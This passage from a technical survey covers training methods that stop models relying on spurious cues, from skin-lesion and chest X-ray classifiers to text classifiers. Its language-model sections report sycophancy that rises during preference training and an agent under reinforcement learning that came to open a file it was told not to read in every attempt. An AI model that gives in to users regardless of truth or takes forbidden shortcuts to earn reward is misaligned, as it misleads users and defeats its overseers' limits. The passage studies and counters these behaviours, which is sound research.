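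They added the missing objects in training, matching them by identity as well as location, and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. When answer frequencies differed between training and testing, accuracy was 62.5% with the corrected inputs alone, 64.2% with HINT added and 68.8% with VisFIS added. With the original flawed inputs, HINT had lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 54.8%. So better guidance helps, and bad data caused part of the earlier failure. But correcting the inputs raised accuracy by 6.6 points, much more than adding HINT did.

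### Checks for real success

The most direct check is a test set in which the cue is absent or points to the wrong answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses both. The researchers trained a network on images of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch on some of the dogs, then tested it on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as the patch became more common among the training dogs. A misleading cue is a more demanding test than a missing one. For example, a logistic model with a weight of 1.2 on the core feature and 0.8 on the cue gives the right answer a probability of 0.77 when the cue is missing (set to 0) and 0.60 when it points to the wrong answer. Friedrich and colleagues only removed the patches from their ISIC test set, so their test couldn't show whether a patch beside a cancerous lesion would change the diagnosis.

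Shrestha and colleagues' results show why tests of a method also need a control with uninformative masks. The control masks should be the same size as the real ones and avoid the cue, because a random mask that happens to cover the cue is partly correct. VisFIS passes such a control, but CDEP on Decoy MNIST does not.

Explanations are a useful check if they come from an attribution method that training didn't penalize. Without such a check, Ferreira and colleagues' top-layer penalty would have looked like a success. The score needs to be compared with a reference, ideally the score of a model trained on data without the cue, because a method like LIME may highlight part of the marked area in any model. Even a good score is only supporting evidence, since heatmaps and predictions were only loosely related on Viviano and colleagues' X-rays.

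Finally, Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy, because a model that has learned the right reasons shouldn't do drastically worse on its training data. Some decline is normal if the cue was helping. On the clothing images, training accuracy was 99.5% with ordinary training and 98.7% for a network trained without swatches. The input-gradient penalty also gave 98.7%, as a model that ignores the swatches should. CDEP gave 89.8% and the Grad-CAM penalty 90.2%, declines much larger than losing the cue can explain. These two methods also gained the most on the clothing images from masks in the wrong place.

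## Skin-lesion and X-ray models

Researchers use medical images to test these methods on cues they did not add themselves. The best-known example is the ISIC collection of skin images, where about half of the non-cancerous lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do.

A network that has learned this cue may call a harmless lesion cancerous because there is no patch, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. It may also call a cancer harmless because there is a patch beside it, which can leave the patient untreated. The second error is far more dangerous, but ordinary tests on ISIC can't detect it because the collection has no images of cancers with patches. Researchers therefore report results for three groups instead of the usual four.

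### Fewer false alarms but more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ISIC with several of the methods from earlier sections. The table gives the accuracy on each group over three runs. The last column is the average of the first two.

| Training method | Cancers | Non-cancerous, no patch | Non-cancerous, patch | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
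| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 55.9% | 96.5% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 63.2% | 67.1% | 99.0% | 65.2% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 62.2% | 72.1% | 98.9% | 67.2% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 62.3% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 71.7% | 65.4% | 99.0% | 68.6% |
| Interval bounds | 67.7% | 68.4% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Projected gradient descent and gradient penalty | 70.4% | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.0% |
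| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 68.9% | 66.6% | 99.6% | 67.8% |

Every method detected fewer cancers than ordinary training did. Out of 1,000 cancers, ordinary training would miss about 204, the gradient penalty about 368, and projected gradient descent with the gradient penalty about 296. The gradient penalty would avoid about 112 false alarms per 1,000 harmless lesions without patches, but in a screening tool that does not make up for the extra missed cancers. The size of the drop in detection is uncertain, because the detection rate had a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs with ordinary training and 11.3 with the gradient penalty.

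Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2% with the gradient penalty despite this loss, because it weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

Some of the loss probably comes from removing the patch as a cue. All the cancers in ISIC lack a patch, so a network can treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer. This helps it detect the cancers in ISIC for a bad reason and also causes false alarms. When a network stops using the cue, we expect it to detect fewer of these cancers and raise fewer false alarms.

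The last column covers only lesions without patches, where the patch can't help tell the classes apart. On this measure, the gradient penalty is slightly worse than ordinary training and the best combination is slightly better. The penalty seems mainly to have made the network less likely to predict cancer, without making it better at recognizing cancer. Lowering the threshold for a positive result could catch some of the missed cancers, but it would also bring back the false alarms. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that all detect the same share of cancers, and then count the false alarms.

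A more direct test suggests that the networks still used the patch. Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in non-cancerous images with an average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for projected gradient descent, from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with the gradient penalty. If the networks had ignored the patches, accuracy should barely have changed. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points after the change. The test also didn't include networks trained the ordinary way, so it doesn't show how much the methods had reduced reliance on the patch.

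The researchers also noticed that images with patches consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. This may be a second cue, and the masks don't cover it.

### Other results on skin images

Rieger and colleagues had reported a better result for CDEP on the same collection. They started from VGG-16, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrained only its last layers. Their measure was AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold:

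| Training method | AUROC, images without patches | AUROC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87 | 93 |
| Ordinary training without the patched images | 88 | 93 |
| Gradient penalty | 75 | 86 |
| CDEP | 89 | 94 |

CDEP did best, but deleting the patched images from the training set came within one point of it without a penalty. The patches also inflate the overall score. With ordinary training, the network scored 93 on all images but only 87 on images without patches, where it has to judge the lesion.

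The gradient penalty's poor result may not be typical. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and couldn't try a wider range of settings. Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP did worse in their own tests because they used a smaller network without pretraining.

Rieger and colleagues generated the masks in these studies with a program, not with a dermatologist's annotations. The program divides each image into regions of similar colour and marks those that differ substantially from what they call "the typical caucasian skin tone". This is a reasonable way to find a bright patch on pale skin, but on darker skin it could mark the skin itself as irrelevant, or even the lesion.

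Ghitu and colleagues used the same masks for R4, their method for bounding the gradient throughout a region. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 78.2% for the random variant, 71.5% for the certified variant and 66.7% for the adversarial variant, compared with 51.7% for ordinary training. Cancers are one of the three groups, so the random variant must have detected at least 78.2% of them on average.

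That may still be fewer than ordinary training detected, even though the random variant had a higher average over the groups (87.3% compared with 82.0%). If ordinary training's worst group was non-cancerous lesions without patches, as in Heo and colleagues' results, its scores on the other two groups add up to about 194%. Neither score can exceed 100%, so ordinary training would have detected at least 94% of the cancers.

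The results on Decoy DERM are easier to interpret, because the colour of its planted corner swatches matches the diagnosis only in the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 48.4% with ordinary training, 68.3% with the gradient penalty, 70.1% with interval bounds and the gradient penalty, and 78.1% with the certified variant. The range over which the gradient could vary was 0.3% as large on the swatch as on the rest of the image with the certified variant, but almost the same size in both areas with the gradient penalty. So R4 works well when the mask covers the whole cue and the cue is unrelated to anything else in the image.

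Real skin images contain many other possible cues. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) lists hair, gel and ruler marks as common artefacts, and surgeons' ink can also appear. As earlier sections described, networks penalized for using the patches then used rulers or dark corners. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) adds skin colour and describes networks that correctly identified melanoma while their Grad-CAM maps lay almost entirely off the lesion.

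Outlining the lesion and treating everything else as irrelevant would cover many of these artefacts at once, though not hair that crosses the lesion. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses lesion outlines in training but doesn't need them for new patients, and its method keeps a little of the surrounding skin as context. In one example, the method correctly identified a melanoma that a network trained on images alone had mistaken for another skin cancer, but a single example doesn't show how often the method helps. The study also applied the method to images from a separate collection, ISIC 2018, without retraining.

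### Tags and other cues in chest X-rays

X-rays often carry text or metal markers that identify the hospital, the department or the side of the body. If a disease is more common in one hospital than in another, a network can predict it by recognizing where the image came from. Heo and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) as evidence that networks have used hospital tags in this way. DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 detection systems, which looked accurate but failed at a new hospital, according to *Weakly Supervised Tuberculosis Localization in Chest X-rays through Knowledge Distillation* (2025). The same paper describes pneumonia networks whose heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as a white box in a top corner.

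Newer architectures can also attend to text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied one attention head, which is one of the parallel sets of attention weights in a transformer layer. On one X-ray, the head put 35% of its attention on a patch containing text, compared with the 0.5% that patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The head concentrated on corners in 123 of 200 X-rays. High contrast within the corner predicted this, but brightness did not. These results show where a cue could enter the network, but attention alone doesn't establish how much the cue affects the diagnosis.

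A mask can easily cover a tag in the corner, but other cues are harder to mark. *RoentMod*, a study of synthetic changes to X-rays, notes that networks can estimate age, sex and body size from an X-ray, and that these can become shortcuts when a disease is more common in some groups. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on parts with no medical relevance. It also found that a network looking for glaucoma in eye photographs could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it, which a mask or box would not reveal.

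A feature that acts as a shortcut can also be legitimate context. In *Mask of Truth*, a radiologist commented that the diagnosis for one image depended heavily on whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front. The beam's direction can be a shortcut, as it was in the pneumonia data that Viviano and colleagues built, but a network that ignored it completely might misjudge the anatomy. Ideally, the direction would affect how the network interprets the heart and lungs without itself counting as evidence of disease. A penalty that pushes the gradient on a feature to zero can't allow the first use while preventing the second.

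### Training with expert boxes

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) used radiological annotations to constrain Attri-Net, a network that calculates its diagnosis from its explanation. For each disease, a generator produces a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease. A second network is trained to distinguish the edited X-rays from real ones without the disease, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. Logistic regression then makes the diagnosis using only a shrunken version of the map.

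The constraint is a form of the energy loss that Rao and colleagues proposed. It uses the map's absolute values instead of only the positive ones, so it also penalizes evidence *against* the disease outside the relevant region.

Few X-ray collections have enough boxes for this. In ChestX-ray8, only 880 of the 108,948 images have them. Sun and colleagues therefore combined the boxes from different patients with the same disease into one mask and used it for every image without its own box. This is possible because the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. Two of the five diseases in ChestX-ray8 had no boxes, so for those Sun and colleagues used a central square that covers 88% of the image.

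They trained and tested on three datasets separately. The last two columns give the share of attribution inside the region that experts had marked:

| Dataset | AUROC, no guidance | AUROC, guidance | Inside, no guidance | Inside, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 87.3 | 84.8 | 20.7% | 40.0% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 15.8% | 32.7% |
| VinDr-CXR, combined boxes | 78.9 | 77.3 | 7.5% | 15.6% |
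| VinDr-CXR, each image's own boxes | 78.9 | 78.2 | 7.5% | 20.4% |

Guidance roughly doubled the share of attribution in the right place on every dataset, and lowered AUROC slightly. Sun and colleagues suggest that AUROC fell because the unguided networks had been using irrelevant features that also help on these test sets. This is plausible, but distinguishing it from a real loss of diagnostic ability would require a test at another hospital. On VinDr-CXR, exact boxes did better than combined ones on both measures, but about 80% of the attribution was still outside the boxes.

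Sun and colleagues also planted a cue by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert images that showed an enlarged heart. In the network's average map for that disease, the most important 10% of pixels covered 74.7% of the text before guidance and 0.2% after guidance towards the centre of the image.

This is a large change, but the score measures the same kind of map that the loss constrains. The generator's input is the whole X-ray, so the text could in principle still cause it to produce a change over the heart, where the mask allows one. Moving the text to healthy patients' X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change would be a stronger test.

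In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu (2025) tries to reduce the need for boxes by combining human guidance on the network's attention with a second loss that needs no location labels. Shu reports that the combination improves accuracy and generalization.

### Finding the chest drain automatically

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain through the chest wall. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that popular X-ray datasets often include images taken after treatment. A network can then learn to detect the drain. It will look accurate on treated patients but may miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most urgently.

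Fel and colleagues tested whether a program could find this cue by itself. They trained on 1,152 CheXpert images in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. The encoder, RAD-DINO, was pretrained on X-rays and stayed frozen. The procedure had four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder divided the encoder's output into 12,288 features. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax.
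2. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. One version of the prompt asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain or similar object. A more general version asked whether it marked any cue that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax.
3. The program used the features that scored at least 8 to rank 600 other X-rays by how strongly the suspected cue appeared in them. It paired high-ranking and low-ranking images with the same diagnosis.
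4. The differences within the 240 pairs gave a set of directions in the encoder's output. The researchers then trained the classifier with a penalty on its reliance on those directions.

The general prompt identified drains as well as heart-monitor leads, text and image borders. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the program had found several cues.

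Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the training data had equal numbers of patients in all four groups. Several of the automatic versions matched or exceeded 56.0%, but each test group had only 25 patients, so a small lead over balanced training is weak evidence of a real difference. The penalty removed much of the damage from the cue, but the classifier was still poor, since 56% is close to guessing when there are two possible answers.

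Although the method is called automatic, the experiment also depended on drain labels. The language model never saw them, but the researchers used them to select the 600 X-rays, which contained equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis. A hospital whose data is perfectly confounded wouldn't have such a set. The researchers also chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing which patients have drains. Still, a program that can suggest unknown cues would be useful, because a radiologist could check a list of features much faster than they could draw a mask on every image.

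### Learning from a teacher's heatmaps

*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) replaces human annotations with heatmaps from a teacher network that relies little on the cue, because its training data was either very large and varied or free of the cue. A student network learns to reproduce these heatmaps and doesn't train on the diagnoses, so it can't learn the shortcut directly from the link between cue and diagnosis in its data.

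A network can learn to classify from heatmaps alone. In a linear model where each feature's attribution is its weight times its value, matching the attributions on enough images determines every weight. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the principle is similar.

With $g^T$ for the teacher's heatmap and $g^S$ for the student's, the loss that worked best is the total absolute difference divided by the geometric mean of the two maps' sizes:

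$$\frac{\lVert g^T-g^S\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g^T\rVert_1\,\lVert g^S\rVert_1}}$$

The division prevents the student from lowering its loss by shrinking its whole map. Suppose an image has a lung region and a tag, and the teacher's map is (1, 0). A student that relies only on the tag has the map (0, 1) and a difference of 2. Shrinking that map to (0, 0.01) would reduce the difference to 1.01 but make the student insensitive to almost everything. After the division, the loss is 2 for the first map and 10.1 for the shrunken one.

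In the study's tests on detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia in chest X-rays, the method generalized better than 14 others to hospitals not included in training. This result is stronger evidence than a cleaner heatmap, because tags from the training hospitals won't help a model at a new one. It doesn't show that human annotations would work equally well, since the student learns from a detailed map for each image rather than a mask.

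The method needs a teacher that doesn't use the tag, because the student will learn to use it if the teacher does. Boland and colleagues examined a related approach on CheXpert and ISIC images with artificial cues, in which students learn from a specialist teacher's intermediate layers. They found that cues in the teacher's training data do the most harm when they are easy to identify, and they recommend removing those first. A hospital with one confounded dataset still has to find the cues or obtain a teacher from elsewhere.

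### Other hospitals, expert agreement and clinical use

Most of this evidence comes from test images in the same collection as the training images:

| Study | Source of the annotations | Test at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | A program that looks for unusual colours | No |
| Heo and colleagues | The same program | No |
| Ghitu and colleagues | The same program, and the known positions of planted swatches | No |
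| Sun and colleagues | Experts' boxes and outlines, often combined across patients | No |
| Fel and colleagues | A language model's scores for features | No |
| *Training with Explanations Alone* | None, because a teacher network supplies heatmaps | Yes |

Nobody knows how much experts would agree on what to mark. The colour-based masks involve no expert judgement, and Sun and colleagues don't report how well the experts who drew their boxes agreed. Disagreement could be substantial, since the radiologists in Kittisut and colleagues' gaze study often looked at different areas. Experts probably disagree less about the outline of a hospital tag than about the edge of a diseased area, so masks of irrelevant objects may be more consistent than boxes around disease.

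None of the studies in the table describes a system in clinical use or a submission to a regulator. Sun and colleagues call testing with human users a crucial step towards deployment. *RoentMod* notes that clinics have been slow to adopt deep learning for chest X-rays, partly because the systems generalize poorly to new data. A review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found few clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites this review and names shortcut learning as a major reason for the shortage. It recommends checking the data for problems such as text and patient positioning before training, and collecting less biased data where possible.

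## Text, language models and learned rewards

Constraints on what a model relies on can also be applied to text, but annotators often have to provide something other than marked positions in the input. For a small text classifier, they can list irrelevant words instead of drawing image masks. For a large language model, the irrelevant cue may be something like agreement with the user, so people supply examples of the behaviour instead of marking where it occurs.

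One obstacle is that words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Language models turn each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a gradient penalty can act on that vector. But almost no point near an embedding corresponds to a word, so a small gradient there is weak evidence about how the output would change if another word were substituted. The set of replacements is finite, so a program can try them all for a single word. But five marked words with 100 alternatives each give 10 billion versions of the text, so training has to search among them.

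Many cues in text also aren't located in specific words. An answer can flatter the user without using any particular word, and "you're right" is a proper reply when the user is right, so a mask over words can't separate flattery from justified agreement.

A classifier has one score per class, but a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step, so a 300-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 involves 30 million probabilities. Someone has to choose one number to represent the answer before a penalty can measure what that number depends on. Training with the penalty also requires differentiating a second time, which takes time and memory that grow with the model, although purpose-built code has reduced both.

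### A decoy word in film reviews

R4 bounds the gradient on marked features throughout a region, and Ghitu and colleagues adapted it to the language model BERT. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they put one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position.

A list of spurious words, extracted automatically from the reviews, replaces the masks. The plain gradient penalty applies to gradients with respect to the embeddings of listed words. The random variant of R4 also swaps some listed words for others on the list and penalizes the largest gradients it finds. The adversarial variant goes through the listed words in a review one at a time, tries every word on the list in each position, and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient. This greedy search can miss words that matter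 only in combination.

| Training method | Average over groups (± standard deviation) | Worst group (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4% ± 2.3 | 64.7% ± 19.7 |
| Gradient penalty, averaged over random word swaps | 74.0% ± 3.8 | 68.6% ± 25.3 |
| R4, random | 78.2% ± 3.6 | 74.0% ± 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8% ± 2.7 | 83.0% ± 12.3 |

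The first row is what we'd expect from a model that relies entirely on the decoy word, if each group combines a label with a decoy word. All the penalties helped, and swapping listed words helped more than using gradients alone. There is no certified result for text.

With the adversarial variant, however, the worst group's accuracy varied by 12 points between runs (last column), while the average varied by less than 3. This can happen if one group gains when another loses, so the worst group probably changes from run to run. A single trained model's accuracy on its worst group may therefore be well below 83%.

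The task also suits the method because the cue consists of single words that can be listed. Deleting those words before training would have removed the cue without any penalty.

### Training attention away from punctuation

Several studies have trained attention weights in text classifiers to match the words that people marked as reasons for a label. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control missing from earlier work. For each text, they marked as many random words as the annotators had marked, avoiding the annotators' words where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, to classify sentiment, hate speech and a text's stance on a topic.

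Guiding the model with random words often improved accuracy as much as guiding it with human reasons, on texts from the same source and from other sources. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the extra loss works like noise and keeps the model from memorizing. To check, they shuffled the labels so that the model could fit them only by memorizing. Unconstrained BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, while models with either kind of guidance did not. This resembles the visual question answering results, where irrelevant regions worked as well as relevant ones.

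The result changed when they planted a punctuation cue in a share of 500 training reviews. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative reviews. The table gives classification scores (F1, where 1 is perfect) on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The attention loss is mean squared error for BERT and mean absolute error for DeBERTa.

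| Model and guidance | Cue in 25%: unmodified | Cue in 25%: reversed | Cue in 75%: unmodified | Cue in 75%: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human reasons | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human reasons | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

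Human reasons did better than random words here. The comparison is fair because the random words never included the planted punctuation, so both kinds of guidance drew attention away from this cue. But reliance on the cue remained strong. With the cue in 75% of the training reviews, guided BERT scored 0.83 when the cue was missing and 0.01 when it indicated the wrong sentiment. The model had evidently learned something about sentiment, but used it only when the cue was missing.

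With human reasons, stronger penalties raised the score on reversed reviews further, but the right strength differed between losses and datasets. The choice of loss also mattered, since with squared error DeBERTa scored the same with human reasons as with random words.

Explanations would not have shown any of this. The attention weights moved towards the marked words, but SHAP attributions hardly changed, which is consistent with what Ferreira and colleagues found with other attribution methods.

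### Correcting a classifier word by word

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) brings explanatory interactive learning to text with a web page that highlights the words behind a prediction and lets the user click a word to remove or add it. Removing a word sets its target importance to 0, and adding it sets the target to 1. The program then retrains the model with a penalty on the distance between its gradient-based importance scores and the targets. Users can also work from a list of the most influential words in the whole dataset, where one click removes a word from every text that contains it.

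The accuracy tests used simulated users. For sentiment, their clicks came from existing human annotations. With an absolute-error penalty, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.0% on film reviews from another collection, and from 89.0% to 94.4% on restaurant reviews. For hate speech, the simulated user removed words that name ethnic and religious groups, and the results were mixed. None of the six versions of the penalty that Lee and colleagues tried raised accuracy on all three outside collections, and one version lowered it on one collection from 64.5% to 59.3%.

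A group's name raises the same problem as the beam's direction in a chest X-ray. The name shouldn't count as evidence of hatred, but a classifier can't determine whether a sentence attacks people without identifying whom it is about.

Two graduate students annotated 50 texts and needed about 60 seconds per text when clicking in XMD, compared with 110 seconds when marking words from scratch.

### Sycophancy and the preference margin

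The most ambitious test on large language models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user whether or not the user is right. Fel and colleagues measure it with multiple-choice questions. After the model answers, the user says the answer is wrong, and the score is the share of answers the model then changes.

Blank and colleagues had found that this share rises sharply while OLMo 3, an open language model, goes through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It increases the preference margin

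$$m=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training and $\pi_0$ under the model before DPO. (Fel and colleagues use a version that adjusts for the length of the answers.) The margin is a single number for a whole pair of answers, so training can differentiate it.

An annotator would have had almost nothing to mark in the data. A language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. This difference is the suspected cause. If DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the two models, a faint difference repeated over 125,000 pairs could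 be enough to increase sycophancy.

Fel and colleagues therefore annotated the behaviour instead of the data. They collected replies in which the model gives in to a challenge and replies in which it holds firm. The difference between the average activations gives a direction $v$. To check it, they added or subtracted multiples of the direction while the model was answering, which moved sycophancy anywhere from 90% to 0%. A random direction lowered it only to 43%. Training then adds the penalty

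$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\big((v\cdot\nabla_z m)\,(v\cdot z)\big)^2\Big]$$

to the DPO loss, where $z$ is the activation at a middle layer. This is the gradient-times-input penalty from the bird experiments, with the preference margin as the score. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty acts after layer 17 of 32 and covers the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence. The inner derivative therefore passes through only about half of the network.

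The penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving nearly all of DPO's gains on six general benchmarks. Filtering out suspicious pairs, penalizing individual answers and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because DPO raised its sycophancy less and the error bars are wide.

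Two further measurements help explain why the penalty reduced sycophancy with little loss in performance. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers was almost perpendicular to the sycophancy direction, with a cosine below 0.1, so blocking that direction left most of what the model learns from DPO intact. The change was also concentrated in a few layers. When the researchers copied five consecutive layers from the penalized model into an ordinary DPO model, they reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and the benchmark average stayed within 0.6 points.

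The choice of penalty mattered more than it had for birds. Shuffle, the best penalty at an intermediate layer of the image encoder, failed here, and so did adding noise along the direction. Fel and colleagues suspect that these penalties need visible instances of the behaviour in the training data. This is a guess, so nobody can yet predict which penalty will work on a new problem.

After training, the model still represented sycophancy, which a newly trained linear detector identified perfectly. The researchers derived the direction from challenges to multiple-choice answers and tested the model on the same kind of challenge, so the result might not extend to flattery or agreement with a user's opinions. The measure counts changed answers, so a model that never corrected itself would also score well.

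### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also starts from directions in activation space. During fine-tuning, it deletes the activations' component along a direction rather than penalizing the model's dependence on that direction. The finished model runs without the deletion.

Suppose a model scores an answer as $w_1q+w_2a$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $a$ is its agreement with the user, and the weights start at (1, 0.5). Deleting $a$ during fine-tuning leaves the score at $w_1q$, so the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$. That weight stays at 0.5, and the model relies on agreement as much after fine-tuning as it did before. A penalty on $w_2^2$ pushes $w_2$ towards zero.

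Ablation should therefore be enough when fine-tuning would create the unwanted reliance, as DPO does with sycophancy. A penalty can also reduce reliance that existed before fine-tuning. With either method, the network can still encode the concept along another direction if the training data rewards it.

The sycophancy experiments don't compare the two methods. The nearest comparison comes from the bird photographs, where Fel and colleagues deleted the background direction from frozen image features and kept it deleted at test time. Accuracy was about as high as with the penalties. The original background detector dropped to chance after the deletion but stayed intact under the penalties.

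### When the shortcut is an action

A language model acting as an agent can take a shortcut through its actions, such as opening a file that contains the answer. Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file the model was told not to read gave the exact value. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

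To prevent this, they score each attempt by how strongly its activations point along a "prohibited action" direction and subtract that score from the reward. This constrains what the model does rather than what its output depends on. However, it avoids differentiating a generated answer, because reinforcement learning needs only a number for each attempt. The model nearly stopped reading the file, and the share of problems it solved without the file reached 96–98%. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

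These "honest" solutions may also rely on a shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and the researchers describe learning this as the alternative to reading the file. So the high success rate doesn't show that the model learned to solve the task as stated. Chess puzzles, which were not part of training, provide better evidence. The penalized models opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved 48–71% of the puzzles without it, compared with 26% for the original model.

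### Marking what a reward may ignore

Robots can infer people's preferences from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that gives the demonstrated movements high scores. Many functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so the learned reward can depend on irrelevant details. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark those details.

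Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state, including the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop, the person and the table. With each demonstration comes an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads it and produces a mask $m$ with 1 for relevant numbers and 0 for the rest, the reverse of the usual annotation mask. For this instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop, so 13 of the 19 numbers are irrelevant. Training adds the masking loss

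$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|$$

where $r(s\mid\ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to number $j$.

As a simplified example, suppose the state consists of the mug's distance from the laptop, $L$, and from the person, $H$. In the demonstrations, the laptop is right beside the person, so the two distances are always equal. The instruction makes $L$ relevant and $H$ irrelevant. In a new scene, the laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the table. Path A has $L=0.8$ and $H=0.2$, and path B has $L=0.2$ and $H=0.8$.

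| Learned reward | Fits the demonstrations | Masking loss per state | Path in the new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | Yes | 0 | A |
| $H$ | Yes | 0.5 | B, close to the laptop |
| $(L+H)/2$ | Yes | 0.25 | No preference |

Only the masking loss distinguishes the three rewards. It also handles redundant cues better than CAIPI's altered copies do, because it penalizes any change in the reward. If the reward is linear, the loss is zero only when every irrelevant feature has a weight of zero.

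In simulations by Hwang and colleagues, an older method that uses the instruction only as an additional input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as this one. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero also worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's, because a wrong mask then deletes something the robot needs.

GPT-4o mostly made the safer mistake of keeping unnecessary numbers in its masks. With clear instructions, it never marked a relevant number as irrelevant, but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were unnecessary. That share rose to nearly half with vague instructions such as "Stay away." To clarify vague instructions, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and guessed what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. With the clarified instructions, GPT-4o kept fewer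 unnecessary numbers but missed slightly more relevant ones.

The method also worked with 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. The researchers took the path that each learned reward ranked highest and measured how much worse it was than the best available path. This gap was 45% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with the older method, and 59% smaller with perfect masks. However, the robot only chose among recorded paths. A program that searches freely for high reward would be more likely to find states where the learned reward still depends on something irrelevant.

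### Telling a game-playing agent what matters

Masks can also constrain a policy directly. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. A trainer watches a replay, labels actions good or bad, and marks the objects that matter. An object detector proposes the boxes, so the trainer mostly deselects the irrelevant ones. The method, EXPAND, blurs everything outside the boxes in $g$ different ways and penalizes changes in the agent's estimates:

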